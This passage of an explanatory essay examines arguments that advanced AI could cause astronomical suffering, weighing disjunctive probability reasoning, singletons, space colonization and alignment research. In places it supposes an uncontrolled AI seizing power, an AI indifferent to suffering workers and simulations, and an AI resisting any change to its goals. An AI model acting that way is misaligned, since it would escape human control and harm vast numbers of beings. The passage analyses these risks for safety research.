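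This category spans several categories on Gloor's list. If a government orders an AI to torture dissidents, Leighton and Veldran would call it misuse. If an AI in charge of the economy builds ever more factory farms because people have always eaten meat, they would blame flawed values. Their other examples include an AI that spreads wild-animal suffering, one that creates more lives containing severe, chronic suffering, and one that optimizes a measure that excludes suffering. Screening for malevolence would not prevent these outcomes, because they can happen without anyone involved being malevolent.

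Leighton and Veldran are especially worried that an AI could make current values permanent. If someone had built a superintelligence at the height of the Atlantic slave trade and taught it the values of the traders and their customers, it might have kept slavery going forever. One might instead build an AI to follow the values people would hold after long reflection, which would probably correct many errors that come from ignorance or habit. But *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that sadists may enjoy cruelty for its own sake and fanatics may think it morally good, so reflection might not change their minds.

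Leighton and Veldran's recommendations include responsible human control of AI. It would not improve anyone's values or prevent the misuses of AI that Leighton and Veldran list, but people could still change their minds, or replace whoever was in charge, if they came to see that what they had asked for was wrong.

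## Whether many routes make astronomical suffering likely

Each route to astronomical suffering depends on several uncertain assumptions. Still, Althaus and Gloor warned in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay against dismissing the routes one at a time. They accepted that the scenarios are speculative, but called it a "disjunctive prediction" that extremely powerful agents with alien values and no compassion might cause vast suffering. A disjunctive prediction is true if at least one of its parts is true. So even if suffering workers, simulations and threats are each improbable, there may be a fairly high chance that at least one of them happens.

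People reason this way about ordinary dangers. A house can burn down because of a bad wire, a candle or lightning, so an owner deciding whether to buy insurance should consider the total risk of fire. Althaus and Gloor go further and say that if just one possible action would both advance the AI's goals and cause vast suffering, the AI would take it "without reservation". That doesn't follow, because the AI would compare the action with the alternatives and choose a painless one if it worked slightly better. The prediction will come true only if a painful method is the best available for at least one large job. One such job would be enough, so the argument is still disjunctive.

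### How people judge disjunctions

Althaus and Gloor think people underestimate the danger partly because they are bad at judging disjunctions. They cite *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1993), in which people read brief descriptions of cases and ranked seven categories that each case might belong to. Some categories contained others, as South America contains Brazil.

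Each of four groups ranked the categories by a different criterion: how probable they were, how willing the participants were to bet on them, which they would predict, or how well they suited the description. Everything in Brazil is also in South America, so it is a mistake to rank Brazil as more probable or to prefer to bet on it. But someone making a prediction may reasonably prefer an informative answer to a safe one, and no formal rule governs how well a category suits a description. Yet Bar-Hillel and Neter found that people ranked the smaller category above the larger one about equally often in all four groups.

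*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes one of Bar-Hillel and Neter's items, in which participants read about a letter home from a country with snowy mountains, clean streets and flowers on the porches. About 75 percent thought the writer was more likely to be in Switzerland than in Europe. Bar-Hillel and Neter argue that people judge how closely a description resembles a category, and the letter sounds more typical of Switzerland than of Europe as a whole.

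This is good evidence that people's probabilities can be inconsistent, but it doesn't show which of them are wrong. Someone who gives Switzerland 60 percent and Europe 40 percent may have set Europe too low, as Althaus and Gloor assume, or Switzerland too high. Bar-Hillel and Neter point out that the disjunction fallacy is formally the same error as the better-known conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. In the standard example, people read about Linda, who fits the stereotype of a feminist, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller of any kind. A vivid story about an AI that simulates a million terrified soldiers could likewise seem more probable than it is.

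Other experiments are closer to what Althaus and Gloor need because they use explicit statements of the form "A or B". Carlson and Yates's *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* describes two studies in which people very often judged such a statement less likely than one of its parts. The errors were consistent with participants averaging the likelihoods of the parts, and did not come from misreading "or" as "one but not both". *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) discusses a larger study in which 1,451 Americans each gave 78 probability judgements shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Participants reliably made the same kind of error on the questions about disjunctions, such as Trump winning Nevada or Biden winning Georgia.

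If people average the probabilities of many unlikely routes, they will badly underestimate the chance that at least one occurs. The average of twenty 2 percent probabilities is 2 percent, even if the chance that at least one of the twenty events happens is much higher. Althaus and Gloor quote a similar explanation from Hastie and Dawes, who think people start from the low probability of a single event and don't raise it enough. Hastie and Dawes add that hard-to-imagine events may seem less likely than they are, which would lower the estimate for the whole list.

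*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) instead attributes these errors to random noise in people's judgements. If so, the disjunction fallacy should be most common when one event is likely and the other is not. The routes in the catalogues are supposed to be unlikely, so readers may seldom commit the fallacy when judging them, but they could still underestimate the total probability.

### Suffering in addition to extinction

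If people consider only utopia and extinction, as Althaus and Gloor complained, they might also underestimate the chance that AI goes badly wrong. This is a different claim from the one about many routes, because it concerns what suffering adds to extinction. Let E be the event that AI causes human extinction, and S the event that it causes astronomical suffering. Then

P(E or S) = P(E) + P(S) − P(E and S).

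The last term is there because both can happen in the same future, for example if an AI kills everyone and then builds workers that suffer. Without it, the formula would count those futures twice.

Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a probability of 20 percent, astronomical suffering has a probability of 10 percent, and both happen in 8 percent of futures. The chance of at least one is then 20 + 10 − 8 = 22 percent, compared with 30 percent if the two never overlapped. Someone who considered only extinction would underestimate the chance of disaster by just two percentage points. But they would also underestimate how bad two fifths of the extinction futures were, because those futures would also contain astronomical suffering.

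### Independent routes and shared preconditions

How much an extra route adds to the probability of suffering depends on how it is related to the others. If there are n independent routes and each has probability p, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In an invented example, four independent routes at 2.4 percent each give a total of about 9.3 percent, and twenty give about 38 percent.

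Now suppose that every route needs the same two preconditions: computer programs must be able to suffer, and an AI indifferent to suffering must gain control of enormous resources. Say the chance that both hold is 12 percent, and that if they do, each route has a 20 percent chance of happening, independently of the rest. The probability of any single route is then 0.12 × 0.2 = 2.4 percent, the same as before. The probability of at least one is

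0.12 × (1 − 0.8^n).

| Number of routes | Fully independent | Same two preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 38% | 11.9% |
| 100 | 91% | 12.0% |

The last column cannot exceed 12 percent, however many routes there are, because every route fails if either precondition fails. A long list of routes is therefore much weaker evidence that astronomical suffering is likely if the routes depend on the same assumptions.

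The disjunctive argument is much stronger for someone who already accepts the preconditions. Four routes then give a 59 percent chance of astronomical suffering, and twenty give about 99 percent. Althaus and Gloor assume some of the preconditions, because they start from an extremely powerful AI with no compassion. Someone could agree that such an AI would almost certainly cause vast suffering, but think it unlikely that anyone will build one or that its machines could feel anything.

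For the same reason, learning about the preconditions may be more useful than thinking of new routes. Going from four routes to eight raises the total probability from 7.1 percent to about 10 percent, while doubling the probability of the preconditions raises it to about 14 percent.

Some routes exclude each other. If a single AI ends up in charge, it can't be both controlled and uncontrolled in Gloor's sense, so we can weight the chance of astronomical suffering in each kind of future by how likely that future is, then add the results without double counting. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of being controlled, 10 percent of being nearly controlled and 60 percent of being uncontrolled. If the chances of astronomical suffering in these cases are 5, 20 and 15 percent, the total is 1.5 + 2 + 9 = 12.5 percent. These figures are invented too, but anyone who disagrees with them can at least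 say which one they would change.

### Which preconditions the routes share

The most widely shared precondition is that software can suffer. The following table shows how far each of the main routes depends on it.

| Route | Does it need software that can suffer? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and subprocesses | Yes, unless the workers are biological | An AI, or people in control of one, who don't mind the suffering |
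| Simulations | Yes | Questions that coarse models can't answer |
| Threats and war | Mostly, though a threatener could hurt living people and animals | At least two powerful agents that fail to make a deal |
| Near misses | Mostly, though an AI could create biological people | Goals close to human values, with a harmful error |
| Faithful service to harmful values | Not for punishing living people or farming animals | Cruel or careless people in control |
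| Wild animals on other planets | No | Someone who wants to spread life |

If no software can suffer, simulations are ruled out as a route to astronomical suffering, and workers and subprocesses almost are. Near misses and threats become much smaller dangers, since filling a galaxy with bodies is far harder than filling it with programs. Punishment, animal farming and the spread of wildlife would remain. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, there may be relatively little incentive to create biological life in the far future. It adds that people who value undisturbed nature might not accept a digital substitute, so the spread of wildlife makes the case for astronomical suffering somewhat less dependent on machines being able to suffer.

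Most of the routes also depend on someone using resources far beyond Earth's. They wouldn't have to reach other galaxies, because a single star might support 10^25 minds, according to a published estimate. But if a permanent obstacle kept civilization to its present size, every route could cause less suffering.

Other preconditions conflict with each other. A near miss needs an AI with values close to ours, while indifference to its workers is more likely in an AI with values far from ours. Progress on alignment could therefore make workers safer but a near miss more likely. This makes the list as a whole somewhat more robust than either route alone, although fully successful alignment could rule out both.

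Sotala's 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies disjunctive reasoning to an earlier stage. It considers different ways an AI might become dangerously capable and acquire the autonomy to act on its own. An AI could use any of these to gain power, but for most of the catalogues' routes it would still have to go on to create suffering. In symbols, the structure is

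(A₁ or A₂ or …) and (B₁ or B₂ or …),

where the A's are ways to gain power and the B's are ways to cause suffering with it. Extra A's raise the probability of all the B's together. If they increase the chance that an AI escapes control from 20 to 30 percent, every route that depends on such an escape becomes one and a half times as likely. The routes still share a precondition, but it is now easier to meet.

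### The steps within each route

Each route also requires several things to be true. In the suffering workers route, an AI has to gain power, be indifferent to suffering, and need workers with minds. Those minds have to be able to suffer, and the painful design has to beat the painless ones. If each of these five conditions has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole route has a chance of about 3 percent.

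People tend to misjudge conjunctions too. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* reports an experiment in which averaging the probabilities of the parts accounted for about 49 percent of the variation in people's judgements of the whole. A reader who averaged the probabilities of the worker route's five steps would give the route a 50 percent chance instead of 3 percent. So although averaging makes people underrate the chance that at least one route on a long list occurs, it also makes them overrate the chance of each route.

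These errors can cancel out. Twenty independent routes with five such steps each would have a combined probability of about 47 percent, close to the 50 percent that a reader who averaged everything would estimate. With only four routes, the combined probability would be about 12 percent, and the same reader would be far too worried. Althaus and Gloor mention only the error that leads people to underestimate the danger.

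Counting the steps in a route can mislead, because one can describe any event in a hundred steps, and most of them may be nearly certain. The route's likelihood depends on how doubtful the steps are. For example, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, nobody knows how feasible it is to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, then according to the guide, this cause would not lead to astronomical suffering by default. That single step could make the route very unlikely.

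### Unforeseen routes and the precedent of evolution

The lists are surely incomplete. Tomasik thought it plausible that something totally unexpected, such as a discovery in physics, neuroscience or philosophy, would account for most future suffering. Factory farming is a good historical example, since someone listing the dangers of new machinery in 1800 would probably have missed it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that its rise may have caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020.

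Unforeseen routes would raise the overall probability most if they didn't depend on the preconditions of the known ones. In the earlier example, four routes with shared preconditions gave an overall probability of 7.1 percent. Adding one independent route with a 5 percent chance would raise this to about 11.7 percent, nearly as much of an increase as sixteen more routes with the shared preconditions would bring.

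But there may also be unforeseen obstacles. Perhaps all useful computation is painless for a reason nobody has thought of, or future people will find an easy way to detect suffering. We can't conclude from ignorance alone that an estimate of 10 percent is too high or too low. Ignorance is a better argument against an estimate of one in a billion, because the true probability could be much higher but can be at most one in a billion lower.

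Althaus and Gloor also find weak support for their prediction in evolution, which they describe as a "morally indifferent optimization process" that nevertheless created vast amounts of misery in wild animals. The example does show that large-scale suffering can arise without any wish to hurt anyone. Wild animals also suffer in many ways, including from hunger, parasites and predators, so evolution is a closer parallel to the disjunctive argument than a single accident would be.

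However, evolution is only one case, and it is a biased sample because only a process that produced minds could have produced people to study it. If a thousand other optimizing processes had filled their planets with unfeeling machinery, nobody would be there to observe the result. We would therefore see suffering in our own past even if such processes rarely cause any, so Althaus and Gloor were right to qualify their claim with "weakly".

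The guide gives two general reasons to think suffering risks are very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to pursue goals other than increasing suffering. The lack of evidence is unsurprising for a technology that doesn't exist yet, but it means the argument for these risks depends on analogies. The point about goals is a good reason to doubt that most agents would be deliberately cruel, but it applies much less to suffering workers and simulations, where the suffering is a side effect.

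### Happiness as a counterweight

Optimists expect future people to use their power well. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's 2003 argument that a civilization capable of colonizing space on a massive scale could probably also make its members' lives worth living. In the optimists' favour, they add that people have both selfish and altruistic reasons to want a good future, while nobody wants things to go badly for its own sake. (The last claim is too strong, since sadists exist, but it is true of most people.) But they argue that being able to prevent suffering doesn't ensure that anyone will, noting that an estimated 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food was wasted.

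The effective altruists who told Althaus and Gloor to expect a million times more happiness than suffering were making a much stronger claim. Althaus and Gloor granted that most people want more happiness and less suffering, and that technology has often improved human welfare. But good intentions don't guarantee good results, and technology has been bad for farmed animals. They thought that allowing for unknowns and mistaken models should bring the expected ratio closer to even.

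A small doubt does greatly lower the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure the ratio will be a million to one but allows a 1 percent chance that the two will be equal. If all the futures are the same size, the expected ratio falls to about 200 to one. To keep it above 500,000 to one, they would have to put the chance of an even split below about two in a million. Hardly anyone could justify that much confidence, but it is less clear why the alternative should be an even split, since most people prefer happiness and have some ability to produce it. And 200 to one is still very good for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally.

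Sotala and Gloor report that Carl Shulman offered a more specific reason for optimism in 2012. Civilizations might devote some resources to computers designed to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. These computers could produce so much more feeling than ordinary minds that they would account for most of the pleasure and suffering in existence. Even a weak preference for kindness over cruelty might then be enough to make the future happy on balance.

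For example, suppose optimized matter produces 1,000 times as much feeling per unit of energy as ordinary minds. A civilization uses 1 percent of its energy for optimized happiness, 0.1 percent for optimized suffering, and the remaining 98.9 percent for ordinary minds that are all miserable. If each percent of energy used for ordinary minds produces 1 unit of suffering, the future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 100 + 98.9 = 198.9 units of suffering. Happiness exceeds suffering by about 801 units, even though nearly all the energy goes to miserable minds.

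Shulman's argument assumes that optimized happiness is as good as optimized suffering is bad, which people with suffering-focused views would deny. It also requires somebody who wants to create optimized happiness, and Sotala and Gloor point out that a singleton without compassion could prevent any from existing. An uncontrolled AI in sole charge would be such a singleton, so the argument gives little reassurance about many of the futures in the catalogues.

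Even where the argument works, it counts only against Sotala and Gloor's two net suffering outcomes, at a single time and across all generations. It does so most clearly if one weighs total feeling instead of counting lives. It doesn't make astronomical suffering less likely. In the example, optimized suffering uses only a thousandth of the energy but accounts for about half of all the suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore thought that the possibility of matter optimized for suffering made astronomical suffering more likely, partly because civilizations might use it for extortion.

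An indifferent AI might run happy subroutines as well as suffering ones, and Althaus and Gloor admit that many of the sources of suffering they list could just as well produce unintended pleasure. They reply that anyone who gives suffering at least some priority will still tend to see a random mixture of the two as bad. They also think far fewer arrangements of matter would be very valuable than very bad, because what people value is complicated.

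Their example is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles and lasts for a few seconds. Many people wouldn't care much whether such a brain was briefly blissful, since the bliss would be unconnected to any life or wish, but many more would be troubled if it was in agony. This describes common intuitions fairly, but it won't persuade a classical utilitarian, who would count a second of bliss regardless of who had it. The example also doesn't show that indifferent processes produce agony more often than bliss.

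Neither accidental happiness nor Shulman's optimized happiness is a reason to doubt that astronomical suffering will occur. If an AI created 10^20 minds and half of them were in torment, the happiness of the other half could make the future better on balance without reducing the number in torment.

### Published estimates

None of the three main lists gives an overall probability of astronomical suffering. In their 2016 essay, last edited in 2019, Althaus and Gloor call the probability "significant" and difficult to assess. Sotala and Gloor wrote in 2017 that suffering risks were "of a comparable severity and probability" to risks of extinction. They supported this by describing the routes, but did not estimate the probability of either outcome. In an essay last updated in 2019, Tomasik gives a probability of about 70 percent that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduces,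 which is a different claim. Saad's 2023 estimates are for large simulations with conscious minds, which need not involve astronomical suffering.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its guide (2023 or later) that the worst suffering risks seem "much less likely" than human extinction. It acknowledges that this makes preventing them less valuable to people who expect the future to be very good.

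The guide's view may be less of a retreat from the 2017 paper than it seems, because the two use different standards. A large spacefaring civilization could meet Sotala and Gloor's standard even if only a tiny minority were unhappy, while the guide compares extinction with the worst cases. Someone could think that a small unhappy minority is about as likely as extinction, and that a galaxy full of torment is far less likely.

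## Whether superintelligence could prevent astronomical suffering

Building a superintelligence makes astronomical suffering more likely only if a future without one would contain less of it. Sotala and Gloor thought this future could also go very badly. They argued that competition can drive a civilization into misery that none of its members want, and that a singleton could stop this. Since a singleton would most likely be a superintelligence, they hoped a superintelligence with suitable values could prevent suffering that scattered people, companies and states could not.

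### Misery that nobody chose

Sotala and Gloor's most vivid example comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined an economy in which most minds are digital copies of human brains that work constantly. Anxious or unhappy minds might turn out to be more productive than happy ones. He compared the copies' lives to running on a steep treadmill, gasping for breath, while a timer counts down to the next break, which is 49 years away and will also be the runner's death. Bostrom didn't claim that this future was inevitable.

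Competition can produce such an economy even if nobody wants it. Suppose 100 companies of equal size employ happy digital workers. One of them switches to anxious workers and grows 2 percent a year faster than the rest. After 350 years, it is about 1,000 times as large as any of the others and makes up 91 percent of the economy. The other owners can switch too or see their share of the economy dwindle to almost nothing. A tax on anxious workers would stop this if it outweighed their advantage, but it would have to apply everywhere, since companies in one exempt country could outgrow all the others.

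The blogger Scott Alexander described many situations of this kind in 2014, including arms races and the overuse of shared resources. In each, people have to sacrifice something they value or lose out to someone who will. Nearly everyone would be better off if every country halved its military and spent the savings on infrastructure, but nobody has an incentive to make it happen. Factory farming follows the same pattern, because a farmer who gives hens more room has higher costs than neighbours who don't. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Sotala said he saw no consistent global trend towards less suffering as technology advanced.

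Sotala and Gloor also doubt that people's moral instincts are strong enough to resist these pressures. They cite the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who think evolution left people biased towards the near future and numb to the suffering of large numbers of people. They also cite the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that morality evolved to help members of a group cooperate with each other and fight off outsiders, which would make it poorly suited to reaching global agreements.

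All this is good evidence that competition can destroy things people value. That loss need not involve suffering, since a world of efficient machines that feel nothing would have lost everything people value. Sotala and Gloor give two reasons to expect something worse.

The Anna Karenina principle says that some things succeed only if many conditions all hold. It is named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Jared Diamond used it to explain why people have domesticated so few animals, since a single unsuitable trait makes a species useless to a farmer. Similarly, if a good society needs ten independent things to go right and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of getting all ten is only 35 percent. But this mainly suggests that a very good future is hard to reach, because a society that fails on one condition might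 be dull or unfair without being full of agony.

The other reason comes from a 2001 review of many areas of psychological research, in which Roy Baumeister and colleagues concluded that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. On average, people never fully recover their former well-being after a divorce, the death of a spouse or a disability, while the boost from a marriage or a new job almost disappears with time. If random changes are usually for the worse and the effects of bad changes last longer, unguided development could produce a great deal of suffering.

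Sotala and Gloor mention some evidence against this. In one study, people in the slums of Calcutta reported more satisfaction with their lives than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. However, the study mainly measured how people judged their lives, which can differ from how often they feel bad. These findings also concern evolved human minds. A company that could edit its digital workers might let them recover from bad events at once, or prevent them from ever recovering, whichever was more profitable.

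### Happy workers and lazy people

Hanson argued in 2016 that copied brains would spend most of their time working but would generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor object that he relies on a coincidence between what the economy rewards and what is good for the workers. The objection is fair, but Bostrom's scenario relies just as much on the economy rewarding what is bad for them. Competition would spread cheerful workers just as quickly as anxious ones if the cheerful ones were 2 percent more productive.

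Different jobs might also favour different moods. If anxiety helped with only 1 percent of jobs, a star with 10^25 minds would still have 10^23 anxious workers. So even if Hanson is right about the typical worker, the future could contain astronomical suffering if the anxiety was severe enough.

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (West, 2017) makes a more general case for optimism. West had expected the future to be bad if humans survived, but a conversation in late 2014 changed his mind. He argues that lazy people cause suffering only when it saves them effort, and that the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering.

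The argument depends mostly on the claim about efficient solutions, which is also its least certain part. West and Bostrom agree that the most efficient method tends to be adopted, and disagree only about whether that method is likely to cause suffering. Factory farming shows that a painful method can remain the most efficient one for decades.

How far we can rely on laziness also depends on competition. A lazy person with time and money to spare may accept a slightly more expensive method because it is kinder, but a company in a close race can't afford to. West's optimism is therefore more convincing for a society without fierce competition, which a singleton could create if it wanted to.

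### What a singleton would have to care about

A singleton could stop the race between the 100 companies if it cared enough about the digital workers to ban or tax the painful method, even if its values were imperfect. But it would prevent suffering only in the kinds of mind it cared about.

Tomasik doubts that a superintelligence would work out what is morally right and then do it, as some people expect. He doubts that there is a moral truth to discover, and adds that a superintelligence that discovered one might not care, just as many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay that Gloor wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes the same point with a superintelligent spam filter. The filter might fully understand why people object to being killed, but it would kill everyone anyway to stop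 them from sending spam.

Tomasik lists several conditions that would have to hold for human values to shape the future. There would have to be a singleton that wasn't a blind optimizer, it would have to keep its values as it rebuilt itself, and its designers would have to care about more than their own gain. If each of these four conditions had a 60 percent chance given the ones before it, they would all hold only about 13 percent of the time. (The figure of 60 percent is invented.)

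Even a singleton on Earth might not end competition for good. Tomasik reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that such an AI might fear rivals from other planets. This could push it to build more powerful successors before checking that they shared its goals, so its values might drift.

If the singleton did keep its goals, that would help only if the goals were good. In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor calls AI "the ultimate lever" for influencing the future. The framers of the US Constitution still influence American politics after more than two centuries, but a superintelligence might remain in control for millions or even billions of years. Gloor explains that an AI would try to stop anyone from changing its goals because it would judge the change by the goals it already had. If its makers gave it bad goals by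 mistake, those goals could therefore last as long as good ones would.

Whether creating a singleton would reduce expected suffering depends on how likely it is to have bad values and how much suffering each outcome would cause. Suppose competition would cause 10 units of suffering, a singleton with good values none, and one with bad values 100. Creating a singleton then reduces expected suffering only if the chance of bad values is below 10 percent. If a singleton with bad values would cause only 20 units, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

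A singleton can also make astronomical suffering less likely without reducing the expected amount. If 100 independent powers of equal size each have a 10 percent chance of having bad values and filling their territory with suffering, at least one almost certainly will, and on average ten will. A singleton with the same 10 percent chance of bad values has a 90 percent chance of causing no such suffering, but otherwise it fills all 100 territories, so the expected amount is the same. The singleton reduces that amount only if it is more likely to have good values or if competition would have made the 100 powers worse.

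Another advantage of the scattered world is that some of the 90 better powers might persuade or force the others to stop, whereas nobody could stop a bad singleton. Countries have sometimes ended harmful practices without a world government, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But that agreement was easier because manufacturers could find substitutes, and it didn't have to bind powers in distant galaxies.

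### Tomasik's doubts about colonizing space

Tomasik focuses more on what is likely to happen than on what a well-designed AI could achieve. He estimates a probability of about 70 percent that space colonization would increase total suffering. This estimate leaves out happiness and any deals that people who want to reduce suffering might make. To reach it, he looked for ways colonization could reduce suffering, and for most of them he found a corresponding way it could increase suffering at least as much.

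One hope is that probes could relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, which David Pearce called "cosmic rescue missions". Nobody has found any such animals. Tomasik thought most extraterrestrial life would be more like bacteria or plants, and that even intelligent aliens might lack emotions like ours. Environmentalists would want to leave the habitats alone, and other people might not spend the energy on a rescue unless they planned to mine the planets. Capsules that seed new life would also be easier to send out than probes that rescue existing life.

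If the rescuers succeeded anyway and ended all suffering on a planet like Earth, then used 1 percent of its star's light to run computers, they would be using about 20 million times as much light as reaches the planet. Total suffering would still rise unless the computers produced less than one 20-millionth as much suffering per unit of light as the planet did. This is why Tomasik expected colonization to increase suffering even if every planet within reach contained suffering animals. This comparison is a strong reason not to justify colonization by rescue missions alone. However, a singleton determined to prevent suffering could run computers that didn't suffer, if it knew how.

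Others argue that people know very little now, so it seems better for humanity to survive, learn more and keep its options open. Humans could then stop spreading into space if they learned it was bad, or use any new way they discovered to reduce suffering. Tomasik replies that this assumes future people will do the right thing. He thinks that if they found an enormous new source of computing power, most of them would use it to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Keeping options open does seem to be worth little if future people will choose badly, but it is worth more if moral views improve along with technology.

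He allows for some discoveries that would mostly help. He sees perhaps a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that large parts of the physical universe contain suffering. Technologically advanced people might then be able to redesign the processes responsible, and most would agree to do so if it didn't mean sacrificing much happiness. He also grants that a civilization that examined all the moral arguments carefully might give suffering more weight, but he doesn't expect the most reflective people to take power.

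Despite his estimate, Tomasik advises people who share his values to cooperate with supporters of colonization. Somebody will probably keep developing the technology, and those who do will end up with most of the power. Opponents therefore have only a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose they have a 0.1 percent chance of preventing all the suffering if they fight, and a 10 percent chance of preventing a fifth of it if they negotiate. Negotiation then prevents 2 percent of the suffering on average, 20 times as much as fighting.

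Tomasik also points to Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. The most successful programs were never the first to stop cooperating, though they could retaliate. He suggests that people on opposite sides could each redirect some of their funding to a project they both support. Confrontation could also damage a cause that most people sympathize with, as the tactics of a few activists have damaged support for animals. He says he resisted this advice when Carl Shulman first gave it, but eventually came to agree.

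### If aliens would colonize instead

Human colonization could still reduce suffering if it prevented something worse. Tomasik thought humans might be more compassionate than the average civilization, partly because they seem more compassionate than the average animal. People also naturally prefer the morals they grew up with. He worked through a hypothetical case in which a human civilization in control of its future caused 0.5 units of suffering and an alien one caused 1 unit.

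If humans were certain to keep control, they should colonize whenever the chance P that aliens would otherwise come is above 50 percent. But evolutionary pressures or a rogue AI might replace human values. Let Q be the chance of that, and suppose the result would be as bad as alien colonization. The value of colonizing from Earth is then

−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q),

compared with −1 × P if humans stay at home. With Q at 50 percent, colonizing has a value of −0.75, so it is better only if P is above 75 percent. Tomasik thought it hard to be that confident when nobody has seen any aliens, and he suspected that a Q of 50 percent was too low.

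The same formula gives the threshold for other assumptions, including a human civilization that prevents all suffering whenever it keeps control.

| Chance that humans lose control (Q) | Aliens must be likelier than this if humans cause 0.5 units | Aliens must be likelier than this if humans cause none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

Good values therefore don't help much if humans will probably lose control. If Q is 90 percent, even perfect values lower the threshold only from 95 to 90 percent.

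A rogue AI might also cause more or less suffering than ordinary aliens would. In a second version, Tomasik assumed that aliens were as likely as humans to lose control of their AI. If a rogue AI caused 10 units of suffering and the chance of losing control was 50 percent, colonizing would be better only if P was above about 95 percent. If a rogue AI caused no suffering, the threshold would fall to 50 percent.

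The comparison usefully separates the disagreements, but it leaves out a lot. Humans might cause more suffering than aliens by Tomasik's standards, since they would probably create minds more like our own, the kind he is most confident can suffer. If both civilizations expanded, they might fight. The calculation also ignores happiness, so someone who values it could favour colonization even with no aliens to pre-empt.

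### Whether alignment research lowers the risk

Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment research as one way to reduce suffering risks. Most people don't want a future full of suffering, so an AI with human values should try to prevent one and avoid creating workers and simulations that suffer. They add that preventing arms races would help, since developers in a hurry take less care over an AI's goals, and that a calmer political situation would also help, with governments keeping existing agreements and not rushing into bad regulation.

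The research they have in mind would give an AI human values. Companies often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting an AI to do the tasks its users set in the way they want. Achieving that would not create a singleton or end competition between the 100 companies. Each company could order a perfectly obedient AI to find the most productive workers, whether or not those workers were happy. An AI that followed everyone's considered values might refuse, but developers have less commercial reason to build one, and people would first have to agree on what those values are.

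Tomasik is less confident than Sotala and Gloor that an aligned AI would cause less suffering than an uncontrolled one. A paperclip maximizer would presumably be less humane than a friendly AI, and some uncontrolled AIs might cause much more suffering. But others might cause less, especially those that try to minimize something. An AI that tried to minimize deaths, for example, might prevent any new minds from coming into existence. He also warns that partly successful alignment research could make a near miss more likely.

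In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor notes that spreading concern for animals and unfamiliar minds may achieve nothing if researchers never learn how to give an AI the values they choose. Alignment research and better values therefore depend on each other. If there were a 50 percent chance that people can choose an AI's values, and a 20 percent chance that whoever chooses them cares about all minds that can suffer, the chance of both would be 10 percent. Raising the first figure to 60 percent would give 12 percent, while raising the second to 30 percent would give 15 percent. With these invented figures, improving people's values does more good than alignment research, but the reverse is true if the two starting figures are swapped.

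Some people who want to reduce suffering disagree that AI should come first. Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) replies at length to Gloor's essay, paragraph by paragraph.

More recent writers have questioned whether preventing an AI takeover is enough, even for people who don't prioritize suffering. Forethought argues that many other ways to improve the far future rival the reduction of existential risk. Much depends on how likely people's moral views are to converge and on whether events in our lifetimes can have lasting effects. If nearly everyone would eventually agree on good values, keeping humans in control until then might be enough; otherwise, the values of whoever controls the first superintelligence matter a great deal.

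*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes how people who work on the far future have shifted their focus from AI takeover towards the danger that a few humans will seize extreme power. One reason it gives is that alignment has gone better than some of them expected. It also observes that keeping other humans alive tends to be useful for human goals. That makes extinction less likely under a human dictator than under a misaligned AI, but it is not reassuring about suffering, because a dictator who needs living subjects may still be willing to hurt them.

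## Designing AI so that failure causes less suffering

If people lose control of a superintelligence, fail-safe measures they took beforehand might still reduce the suffering that follows. This is the central idea of Gloor's 2016 report, and he credited it to Tomasik. According to *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, a fail-safe measure succeeds if the AI's failure is "benign", meaning that it doesn't involve vast amounts of suffering, even if everyone dies.

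### Whether the worst outcomes are easier to avoid

Gloor thought it would be easier to avoid a class of terrible outcomes than to reach one excellent outcome. To bring about a utopia, the right people have to build the AI that gains a decisive lead, have a satisfactory description of good values, know how to program those values, and perhaps also get decision theory (the theory of how an agent should choose) right. Gloor thought that meeting all four conditions was the only safe way to reach a utopia. Sotala and Gloor later wrote that it seems "much easier" to give an AI goals that merely stop it from causing astronomical suffering.

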